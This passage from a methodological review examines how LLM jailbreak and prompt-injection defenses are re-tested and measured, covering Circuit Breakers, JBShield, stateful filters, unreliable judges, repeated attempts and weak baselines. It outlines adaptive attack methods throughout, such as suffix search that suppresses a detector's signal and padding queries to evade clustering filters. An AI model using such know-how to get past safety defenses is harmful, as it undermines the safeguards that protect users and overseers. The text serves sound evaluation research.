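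The results also depend on the model being defended. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. By the measure above, Spotlighting stopped over a third of the attacks that would have worked on GPT-5 Mini, but 1% of those on Gemini. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the search ran once per case and its results vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would also raise the success rate on GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

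The contest's participants as a group outperformed the search program. The best participant alone also outperformed it, succeeding on 75% of the 29 shared scenarios compared with the program's 69%. Two other participants who attempted all 29 did worse than the program.

The contest is less useful for measuring how much protection the defenses still provided. With MELON in place, the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard in place, the share against another version rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the rise probably reflects differences in who tried each challenge and how much effort they made. People also attacked each defense on only one pair of tasks.

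### Circuit Breakers, 2024 to 2025

Circuit Breakers has been through more published re-tests than most jailbreak defenses, so its record can be followed over time. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Nasr and colleagues class it as training against known attacks, but its training data consists mainly of harmful answers, without the attacks that might produce them. Training makes the model's internal state while writing such an answer unlike the state that used to produce it, so the answer breaks down. A second dataset, of ordinary conversations, preserves the rest of the model's behavior.

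Zou and colleagues argued that this should work against any attack, since every jailbreak has to make the model write the harmful answer. Averaged over nine attacks and the plain requests, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. The defense stopped around 90% of the attacks that would have worked, and scores on a general test of conversation barely changed.

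One month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) re-examined the attack that changes the numbers representing words inside the model. Zou and colleagues had reported that it succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral, which looked suspiciously low for an attack with no limit on its changes.

Schwinn and Geisler raised the success rate to 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral by changing the optimization method and starting the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. They then generated 20 answers per request during the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful. With no further tuning, the rate reached 100% on both models. The same attack also succeeded every time against three undefended models, so the defended models did no better than the undefended ones under this threat model.

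However, Schwinn and Geisler consider this threat model unrealistically strong for models that run only on their owners' servers, and relevant mostly to open models. Their result showed that one row of the original table was wrong by a factor of ten, but it did not establish how well the defense would work against someone typing into a chat window.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to attack defended models through chat alone, over as many turns as they liked. Up to three testers worked on each request, for up to 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 51.7% of 240 HarmBench requests against the Llama-3 version of Circuit Breakers, and a successful attack took 13.9 minutes on average. Six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%, counting a request as a success if any of the six worked.

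The success rates above 70% in the summary of Li and colleagues' paper apply to the other three defenses they tested, not to Circuit Breakers alone. One of the three was Cygnet, a closed model that combines Circuit Breakers with other controls. Zou and colleagues had reported an average attack success rate of 0.8% for Cygnet, compared with 3.8% for Circuit Breakers alone. Human testers, however, found Cygnet the easier of the two to jailbreak, succeeding 70.4% of the time. Li and colleagues warn against taking the gap between human and automated attacks too literally, since the people had several turns and the programs had one. Still, a defense meant to work against any attack should be able to handle a longer conversation.

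Some later attacks did fail. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model trained to write gibberish suffixes like those GCG finds, and tests it against a Llama-2 model defended with Circuit Breakers using the published training scripts. The attack succeeded on none of 100 requests, and then on 10 of 520 (1.9%) in a larger set. Because the attack was generic, the result shows only that the defense kept working against the kind of suffix it had stopped before.

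In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request they tried. It produced readable text that a person could type, but an ordinary user could not quite have run the search for that text, because the attacker's score included the probability the model assigned to the forbidden answer.

Sixteen months after publication, Circuit Breakers still had a good record against automatically generated suffixes. Skilled people could get past it about half the time within a working session, and a well-resourced program could always get past it. A paper that cited only the 1.9% or only the 100% would mislead most readers, even though either figure is accurate.

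### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Circuit Breakers left adaptive attacks on text mostly to others, but JBShield reports some, which makes its history a useful comparison.

In *JBShield* (USENIX Security 2025), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues wrote that earlier defenses had not lasted because researchers understood too little about how jailbreaks work. Their own defense looks for two signals in the model's internal state, one indicating that the request is harmful and the other that something is pushing the model to comply. If both are strong enough, JBShield treats the prompt as a jailbreak, then strengthens the first signal and weakens the second so that the model itself refuses. Setting it up takes only 30 example jailbreaks. The team reported that the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 61% to 2% across five open models and nine attacks.

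The JBShield paper also reported 0% on Llama-3-8B for a version of GCG modified to disturb the two signals. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Kemal Derya and Berk Sunar note that the original paper does not describe this modified attack in detail and that its code was not public when they wrote. They therefore had to design their own attack, with full access to the model and the defense, which took them three tries.

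The first attack was designed only to suppress the model's tendency to refuse. It produced suffixes for 98 of 100 requests, but JBShield caught nearly all of them, and only 6 worked. The second attack was designed only to weaken JBShield's harmfulness signal. It produced 94 suffixes, half of which got past the defense and obtained a harmful answer. The third attack combined both aims and produced 88 suffixes, of which 53.4% worked.

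Derya and Sunar calculate the attack success rate only from the suffixes their search produced, so failed searches don't lower it. Out of all 100 requests, the second and third attacks each succeeded on 47. By that count, combining the aims gained nothing. Attacking the detector was enough because JBShield raises an alarm only when it finds both signals. The third attack left the compliance signal in place every time and suppressed the other.

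Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples did not help. When JBShield was also correcting the model's internal state, the attack success rate reached 30.7% at most. These tests covered only suffix attacks on one model, so they don't show that the 2% average was wrong for the nine attacks Zhang and colleagues ran. Ordinary GCG also failed against JBShield in Derya and Sunar's tests. But the 0% success rate for the modified attack did not hold up, since a different modification of the same algorithm worked on almost half the requests.

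Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the model's tendency to refuse at several layers and several positions in the prompt, which gives 15 numbers per prompt, and flags any prompt whose numbers look unlike those of ordinary prompts, whether harmless or openly harmful. An attacker therefore has to suppress refusal while keeping all 15 numbers looking normal. Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works and reached an ASR of 7%, using 13 times as much computation.

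That is a better result than JBShield had against the same researchers, who also describe their attack on RTV more fully than Zhang and colleagues described theirs. But the 7% comes from RTV's own designers, just as JBShield's 0% came from its designers in 2025.

### Other measured gaps

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested eight prompt injection defenses on two small open models acting as assistants with tools. It assumed an attacker with full access to the model and the defense, and adapted a suffix search to each defense. Every adaptive attack succeeded in more than half of the 100 test cases. Without a defense, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases on one model and 9% on the other.

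Those baseline figures come from injections without an optimized suffix, so they can't show how much protection each defense still gave. A better comparison in the same paper is between suffixes that Zhan and colleagues optimized without regard to the defense and suffixes they optimized to get past it. Against a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, optimizing to get past the defense raised the success rate from 24% to 76% on the first model and from 22% to 61% on the second. Against a defense that paraphrases the untrusted text, the rate rose from 53% to 79% and from 8% to 54%.

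Zhan and colleagues built most of the eight defenses themselves from published descriptions, and some consisted only of a warning sentence added to the prompt. Their results are better evidence about these kinds of defense than about the exact numbers reported in any paper.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across seven prompt injection defenses was 21.7% under the strongest static attack against each defense and 41.8% under the strongest adaptive attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 points higher under adaptive attacks.

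The static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests only 40, because running every attack on all 420 would have cost too much. The 40 were chosen from cases where the model was vulnerable, which probably makes the gap between static and adaptive results look larger than it is. Yet Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, including all seven of these, and their adaptive success rates were mostly above 90%. Different models and smaller search budgets may explain the difference. The same defense can look half broken in one re-test and fully broken in another, so a count of "broken" defenses depends on how hard the attackers tried.

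In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each reply and could change its approach, while the defending model treated every message as new. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time with the first message alone and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

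Some of that increase would have happened even if the attacker had not adapted. If each message had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 14% of the time. The defending models were also general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, not published defenses, so there was no original claim to check. The benchmark does show how much a single-attempt test can miss. Jain and colleagues also found that three attacking models together discovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a re-test with a single attacker will also miss some.

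The cleanest comparison is in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), which tests unmodified and adapted attacks on the same 35 harmful requests. The defense stores queries from all users and groups similar ones. Once a group reaches five queries, a second model reads them together and can block the whole group. This should stop attackers who send thousands of slight variations on one prompt.

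Two published attacks succeeded on 77% and 80% of the requests against a filter without memory, but on 0% and 9% against the filter with memory. Sabolić and colleagues then surrounded each query with harmless text chosen to put the queries in different groups, and the attacks succeeded on 97% and 100%. Using the same harmless text every time did not work, and neither did random text, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase. A different adaptation, aimed at the model that reads the groups, raised the success rate of both attacks to 100%.

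Here a success means that the filter let the request through. Nobody checked whether a model would have answered it. The attacker in the first adaptation also knew the filter's settings. Even so, a paper that tested only the two unmodified attacks, both of them strong, could have reported in good faith a drop in attack success from about 80% to under 10%.

### What rate these results support

Without repeats, the studies cover about 23 defenses. Zhan and colleagues tested the Protect AI filter and a version of Prompt Sandwiching, both of which Nasr and colleagues also tested. The seven defenses behind the rise from 21.7% to 41.8% are all repeats too. Seven of the 23 were tested against jailbreaks: RPO, Circuit Breakers, Cygnet, two more from Li and colleagues' human tests, JBShield and the filter with memory. None of the 23 kept attackers out in every re-test.

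Suppose the 23 defenses were a random sample of all published defenses, and all of them counted as failures. If a share *s* of all published defenses could survive such attacks, the chance of drawing 23 failures would be (1 − *s*)²³. This chance stays above 5% until *s* reaches about 12%, so 23 failures out of 23 would still be compatible with about one defense in eight surviving. For the seven jailbreak defenses, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 35%.

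Nasr and colleagues chose these defenses to cover a range of techniques, not at random, and they left out a family that would probably have done well. Systems such as CaMeL decide which actions to take before they read any untrusted text, so injected instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues excluded them because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, and reasonably argued that these systems can handle only some tasks and make the assistant less useful. Still, the "12 out of 12" result excludes the defenses most likely to survive.

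Attackers' choice of targets skews the evidence in the same direction, because they tend to choose defenses that look weak and are easy to run. Schwinn and Geisler examined Circuit Breakers because one of its numbers seemed too good to be true. They also thanked the Circuit Breakers team for releasing code and models, which had saved them much of the work.

Failed attacks are also less likely to be published, because a researcher who tries to break a defense and fails has little to report. The 0 out of 100 result in *AmpleGCG-Plus* was published because it was a short part of a paper about something else. If many other failures have gone unpublished, the published record makes defenses look weaker than they are.

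The results may also be biased in the other direction, overstating how often gains survive. Researchers tend to re-test well-known defenses, often from leading conferences, and the defenses nobody re-tests may be worse on average. Any re-test also gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do, so some of today's partial breaks may become full ones later. I don't expect the opposing biases to cancel out, and we can't estimate their sizes from the studies.

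Results for image classifiers suggest that the share of defenses that survive may depend heavily on how they are selected for attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at one conference, and two held up. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 by hand and circumvented all of them. Both samples are small, but the only survivors were in the study whose researchers had less choice over what to attack.

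Defenses that nobody has re-tested create the most uncertainty. If researchers had published 200 defenses, re-tested 23 and broken all 23, between 12% and 100% of the 200 could be breakable, depending on the other 177. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the untested defenses, and the selection described above makes it risky to assume that they resemble the re-tested ones.

The evidence suggests that when capable attackers choose a published defense and work on it, they usually remove most of its reported gain. This is a good reason to distrust a near-zero attack success rate (ASR) that rests on static or generic attacks, but it does not establish how often defenses across the literature fail.

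### What a sound estimate would need

Researchers have sampled papers in neighboring fields to study how defenses are tested, but not how long the results last. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) covers 183 papers on defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. It found outdated attacks, easy datasets and weak threat models, and concluded that the field may substantially overestimate its defenses. It could not determine how many of the 183 would fail. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviews 22 studies of attacks on AI assistants that use tools, seven of which include defense experiments, and warns that its counts "describe coverage, not defense adaptivity."

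To estimate how often gains survive, researchers would start from a similar list, such as every jailbreak defense that a fixed set of conferences accepted in a given period. They would draw defenses from it at random and announce in advance how much time and computation each would get. They would keep to the threat model in the original paper and report any stronger attacker separately, because a defense could otherwise fail a test that its authors never claimed it would pass. They would also run each attack on the undefended model and publish every outcome, including failed attacks and defenses they could not get to run.

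Survival rates also depend on age, because a defense from 2023 has had more time to fail than one from 2026. Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a trial early, and they count each patient as alive up to the last visit. The same method could handle defenses with different re-test dates, but it assumes that patients who leave are like those who stay. Choosing which defenses to re-test at random would make the equivalent assumption much safer than it is for the defenses re-tested so far.

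The sample would not have to be very large. If 30 randomly drawn defenses all failed, one could be fairly confident that fewer than 10% of the full list would survive the same effort. Human testing would be the main expense. At Li and colleagues' limit of 30 minutes per request, testing 240 requests would take up to 120 hours per defense, or 3,600 hours for 30 defenses. Testing only 50 requests per defense would reduce the total to up to 750 hours but make the estimate for each defense less precise.

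## What a success rate measures and what it is compared with

The judge, requests, attack settings and number of attempts can change a defense's attack success rate (ASR) even if nobody alters the defense or invents a stronger attack. The reported gain also depends on the baseline.

### Judges disagree about the same answers

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with human experts. The comparison used 200 jailbreak prompts with the models' responses, plus 100 harmless examples, and took the majority vote of three experts as the right answer. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

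The last column of the table below adds a calculation to their results, for a hypothetical defense that lowers the true ASR from 60% to 5%. If the true ASR is *a*, and a judge counts a share *t* of successful attacks and a share *f* of failed ones as successes, the reported ASR will be *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False alarms | Missed successes | Reported ASR if the true rate falls from 60% to 5% |
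|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 80% to 66% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 59% to 14% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 63% to 30% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 27% to 11% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 59% to 17% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 61% to 16% |

This defense would seem to lower the success rate by 15 percentage points when responses are scored by string matching, and by about 46 points when they are scored by Llama-3-70B. The gap is probably smaller in real tests, because they contain many plain refusals, which are easier to judge than these examples.

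String matching does worst when a model neither refuses nor helps. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests each and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by string matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier, and 2.7% by a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. It ranked first of the eight attacks by the first two methods and last by the third. The team read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

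For an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, the classifier counted no successes while the language model gave a success rate of 37.3%, so the classifier was not simply more lenient.

Language models are better judges than string matching, but they still make serious errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged answers that really were successes) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of real successes that it flagged). Three general-purpose language models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recalls ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 60% of requests really succeeded, a judge with a recall of 0.06 would correctly flag less than 4% of all requests.

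Gao then added harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the answers. The language models used as judges reversed between 57% and 100% of their verdicts, and a single refusal sentence at the start was often enough to cause a reversal. A defense that taught a model to apologize and then answer anyway could get a very good score from such a judge.

A judge can also be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. The judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The same can happen when comparing a defended model with an undefended one, since defenses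 often change what answers look like. Circuit Breakers, for instance, makes harmful answers break down into incoherent text.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger check, with five attacks on four open models. People labeled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed that only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, even though they counted harmful instructions that wouldn't work. Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

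The "coin flip" description applies to judges only on difficult cases, because the screening removed the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right. But an ASR counts the flagged answers as successes. In one comparison, an attack that sampled up to 10,000 answers per request had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

A panel of judges doesn't solve this if its members make the same mistakes. One of the four judges assessed 54% of the answers correctly overall, but only 17% of those that the other three had all misjudged.

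Shared mistakes especially help a defense when the judge resembles the defense's own filter. If a filter blocks every answer that a certain classifier flags, and the same classifier is the judge, the ASR will be 0% however many harmful answers the classifier misses. Another model with similar training may miss many of the same answers. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested filters as defenses and deliberately used a different kind of judge. On the attack it studied most, that judge and a filter used as a judge differed by up to 40 percentage points, in both directions.

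With enough human labels, researchers can correct a reported ASR for the judge's errors by multiplying it by the judge's precision and dividing by its recall. Gao and *Coin Flip* recommend multiplying by precision, which removes false alarms. Dividing by recall adds back the successes the judge missed, which matters more for a defense paper because missed successes make a defense look better than it is. Both corrections need human labels of the defended model's responses, since the judge's precision and recall may differ on the undefended model.

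### Requests and attack settings

A request belongs in a jailbreak test only if the model ought to refuse it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier comparison of jailbreaks had treated as violations of AI companies' policies. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that one of ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests "succeeded" without any jailbreak. A defense tested on this list would get credit for refusing requests that belong in a test of over-refusal.

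The permitted length of an answer also affects the attack success rate (ASR). In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) changed only the number of tokens a model could write before the judge scored its answer, and ASR measured by string matching changed by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not standardized this token limit.

Most attacks also have their own settings, and papers tend to report results for one or a few configurations. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue for reporting many. They tested nine configurations of PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly revises its prompts to another, and 36 configurations of an attack that teaches the target model a cipher. Against Mistral-7B, the best cipher configuration succeeded on 81% of 100 requests and the average one on 16%, but for every request, at least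 one configuration succeeded. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best cipher configuration succeeded on 17% of requests and the average one on 3%, but for 43% of requests, at least one succeeded. With PAIR against Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, while three instruction templates together succeeded on 88%.

Maple and colleagues propose two measures to go with the best ASR. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds. Variant sensitivity is (best − mean) / best, so it is 0 if all configurations do equally well and close to 1 if very few work.

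Union coverage is the more useful of the two measures for a defense paper, because an attacker can try several configurations. But trying 36 configurations also means making 36 attempts, so some of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from repetition and from the judge's accumulated false alarms. The sensitivity measure depends heavily on which settings are included, because adding ones that never work lowers the mean and makes the best result look less typical.

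### Repeated attempts

Papers use "attack success rate" for different quantities, and their values can be far apart. As *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* explains, the term can mean the share of all attempts that succeed, the share of requests on which any of *N* attempts succeeds, or the share of requests on which any of several attack variants succeeds.

If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the probability that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* = 1% and *N* = 100, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a defense cuts *p* to 0.1%, the attacker succeeds within 100 tries on about 9.5% of requests, but within 1,000 tries on about 63%. For small *p*, the result depends almost entirely on the product *pN*, so ten times as many tries cancel a tenfold cut in the chance per try.

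Real requests differ in *p*, and this spread affects how many succeed over repeated tries. If 10 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, the average success rate per try is 10%, and still only 10% of requests succeed within 49 tries. If every request instead has a 10% chance per try, the average is the same, but 99% of requests succeed within 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they raised Llama 2's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. Across most settings, the average success rate of a single try stayed near 20%, while the success rate over 49 tries rose because more requests had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

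They also re-examined a published comparison in which an attack called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%. Generation Exploitation was counted as successful on a request if the best of 392 answers passed the judge, while GCG was judged on one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the comparison does not show which attack is better.

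A plain request, repeated often enough, can rival a sophisticated jailbreak. Three teams tried this on versions of Llama 2 and got very different results:

- In *CASCADE*, 80 tries per request at a temperature of 1 succeeded on 9% of requests.
- Nguyen and colleagues made 100 tries at a temperature of 0.8. Their language-model judge counted successes on 50% of requests, the classifier on 80%, and string matching on 100%. An informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%.
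- Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% with 50 tries at a temperature of 2.0. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same requests, with a different judge.

The teams used different requests, judges and settings, so we can't tell how much of the gap each choice explains. But the results do show that when a paper compares a many-try attack with a single plain request, some of the gain it attributes to the attack comes from repetition.

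A judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 tries each. *Coin Flip* therefore suggests collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of tries allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the open model Vicuna, the fiction attack scored 32% with one try, while an attack that rewrites requests scored 64% with up to 25. When each had at most five tries, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The second test also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of tries alone may not explain the reversal.

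Zhang and colleagues measured how well defenses withstand repeated tries. They made 100 tries at each of 100 HarmBench requests, mainly against SAGE, a defense that tells the model to assess a request before answering it. On the model Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of the 10,000 tries, and a separate filter stopped 95.6%. About 20 tries got past SAGE, spread over 12 requests, while about 440 got past the filter, all on the same 10 requests. Measured per try, SAGE looks roughly twenty times better, but someone who can keep trying would find the two about equal.

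Their paper ends with four recommendations for anyone who tests a defense.

- Treat a defense's success rate as valid only for the combinations of attacks it faced. SAGE mostly held against a disguised request sent once, and against scrambled text sent 100 times. The disguised request sent 100 times succeeded on 67, 22 and 15 of 100 requests on three models.
- Report the share of requests lost within a stated number of tries alongside the rate per try. On two models, a defense called SemanticSmooth cut the success rate per try by a third, but the share of requests lost within 100 tries fell by only two and four points.
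- If a defense cleans up prompts so that many variants become identical, measure how many really do. Zhang and colleagues built such a step themselves, and it merged none of the variants it was meant to merge.
- Report how many of the answers in a repeated test are different from one another.

The last recommendation came from a bug in their own code. A fixed random seed and a temperature of 0 had made 100 tries nearly identical, and the individual answers showed no sign of this. After they changed the temperature and reran the main experiments, at least 97% of the answers to a typical request were distinct. A low share of distinct answers isn't always an error, because a filter may send the same stock refusal every time.

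The figures of 67, 22 and 15 also depend on what counts as harm. When Zhang and colleagues counted only answers with specific, usable details, the figures fell to 24, 8 and 1. By this standard, the defense still fails on the first model, but the result on the third is consistent with no failures.

### What a small test leaves open

Suppose a defense stops every attack in a test of 100 requests, each tried once. If the attacks' true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^100. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3%, so a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit of 3.6% for the same result because they use a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

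A 3% success rate per try understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each try had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 tries at each request would succeed on about 95% of the requests. A test that tries each of 100 requests once can therefore give a perfect score to a defense that would fail almost completely against such an attacker.

Small differences between defenses are also hard to establish, because one defense can look three times worse than another by chance. If two equally good defenses are tested on separate samples of 100 requests and fail eight times in total, the failures will split 6 to 2 or more unevenly in more than a quarter of such tests. Testing both defenses on the same requests helps, because researchers can then compare them request by request.

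Collecting more answers per request doesn't replace collecting more requests. A hundred tries at each of 100 requests produce 10,000 answers, which measure the defense precisely on those 100 requests but are much weaker evidence of how it handles other requests. Confidence intervals computed from these answers also don't account for attacks that nobody ran.

### Bugs in the attack

An attack that fails because its code is broken can produce the same low success rate as one stopped by a good defense. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues built *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with 12 attacks and 13 judges, after finding errors and inconsistencies in existing code.

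One error comes from how text is split into tokens. GCG searches over token sequences, but a user can only type text, which the system then splits into tokens. Some sequences that the search finds can never arise from typed text. Earlier programs checked only the attacker's suffix for this, so they missed cases where the end of the request merges with the start of the suffix. In 3,000 runs of GCG, a stricter check that covers the request and suffix together caught only 2% more impossible candidates, but 94% of runs contained some.

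Other errors affected chat templates, the hidden markers that show a model where each message begins and ends. Fixing such errors together raised the ASR of GCG on Llama-2-7B by up to 28%, with the same model, requests and attack algorithm. A defense paper using the old code would have reported a lower ASR, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the attack code was the cause.

Processing several prompts at once can also change a model's answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, a common method for this gave the same 256-token answer as processing prompts one at a time in 19% of cases, and the corrected method did so in 71%. Some chat templates insert the current date, so the same test can give different results on different days.

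A shared toolbox lets many people find and fix such errors, but any error that remains affects everyone who uses it. *AdversariaLLM* also assumes that a defense is part of the model, so researchers working on add-on defenses such as SmoothLLM still have to write some of the code themselves.

### Baselines that make a defense look good

Defense papers usually compare a new defense with earlier ones. Authors know their own method well and may spend weeks tuning it, but may run an earlier one with default settings or reimplement it from a short description. Part of the reported gain then comes from the difference in effort. Faulty baselines also made SABRE, a defense for image classifiers, look better than it was.

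Even careful researchers can make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues disclosed that they had given SemanticSmooth's internal judge the original harmful request, which a real system would not have when facing a disguised attack. This made the defense look stronger than it was. The same mistake would have inflated their result if they had been promoting SemanticSmooth, and a similar mistake that weakened a rival would have helped whatever they compared with it.

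Researchers can also inflate a gain by comparing a new defense with ones that have already been broken. The filter that flags statistically odd text, for example, caught none of the readable jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues tried. Beating it on readable jailbreaks therefore shows only that a new defense is better than no defense. Old defenses still belong in a comparison because readers want to see progress, but researchers should say which attacks already defeat them and run those attacks on the new defense too.

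Older target models leave more room for a defense to show improvement. In *CASCADE*, five plain requests in a row succeeded on 58% of harmful requests to Vicuna, a model from 2023, but on only 7% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. A well-known role-play prompt succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna and none to GPT-4o. A defense that blocks this prompt would lower its success rate by nearly 100 percentage points on Vicuna but could not lower it on GPT-4o.

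It is reasonable to use weak models because differences between defenses are easier to see when attacks often succeed. *CASCADE* used Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly for this reason and partly to save money, then checked its recommendations on newer models. Without that check, a large gain on Vicuna is weak evidence that a defense adds anything to a current model.

The simplest baseline is a system that refuses everything, and no defense can beat its attack success rate. To detect excessive refusal, Chao and colleagues matched each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair consists of a request for a business model for a fake charity and a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A defense that reacts to keywords will tend to refuse both.

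A more informative version of the trivial baseline refuses a fixed share *r* of requests at random. This cuts the ASR by the same share, but it also refuses that share of the harmless requests that the model would otherwise have answered. The invented defense from earlier raised over-refusal from 3% to 9%, which corresponds to an *r* of about 6%. Random refusal at that rate would have lowered the ASR from 60% to only 56%, while the defense lowered it to 2%. The defense therefore clearly does more than refuse at random.

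PIGuard, the prompt injection filter that held up best against Nasr and colleagues' attacks, does less well by this standard. With PIGuard, the assistant completed 47% fewer ordinary tasks, while the adaptive ASR fell from 100% to 71%. An assistant that refused a fixed random 47% of tasks would have lowered the ASR to about 53%. PIGuard did far better than random refusal against the fixed attacks, lowering the ASR to 0%. Few defense papers include this comparison, although it requires no new experiments.

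### Many defenses against the same attacks

Comparative studies avoid some of these problems because their authors usually have no defense of their own to promote. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defenses against 19 attacks on 49 models, generating about 3 billion tokens. It used the same helper model for every attack and defense that needed one, and counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum score of 10.

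Every defense lowered the average attack success rate, usually by a third to a half, but none was best on every measure. Defenses that rewrite the prompt while keeping its meaning stopped the most attacks. Some defenses used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model, and some reduced the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. The filter for statistically odd text did little harm to ordinary answers but gave weaker protection. Shen and colleagues considered simple paraphrasing a practical compromise.

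Without any added defense, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, but more than 20% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B. Defenses generally helped small open models the most. A paper that tests only one or two models could therefore report a large or a negligible improvement for the same defense, depending on which models it tests.

The choice of judge mattered here too. Shen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was between 0.07 and 0.13 when they compared string matching with each of the three language-model judges. The language models agreed only moderately with one another, although all three had the same instructions.

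*PandaGuard* did not adapt its 19 attacks to the nine defenses, so its ranking holds only for attackers who don't adapt. SemanticSmooth was among the strongest defenses in that ranking, but it lost nearly all its benefit on two models when Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 tries. Paraphrasing also did much worse against prompt injection after Zhan and colleagues optimized their attack to get past it.

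### HarmBench and JailbreakBench as common yardsticks

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed earlier papers on automated jailbreaks and found at least nine different ways of running the tests, with little overlap in which methods were compared. HarmBench, their attempt to fix this, contains 510 harmful requests, 110 of which include an image. It sets answer length at 512 tokens and supplies a classifier to judge the answers. They first tested 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses, and no attack or defense was effective in every case.

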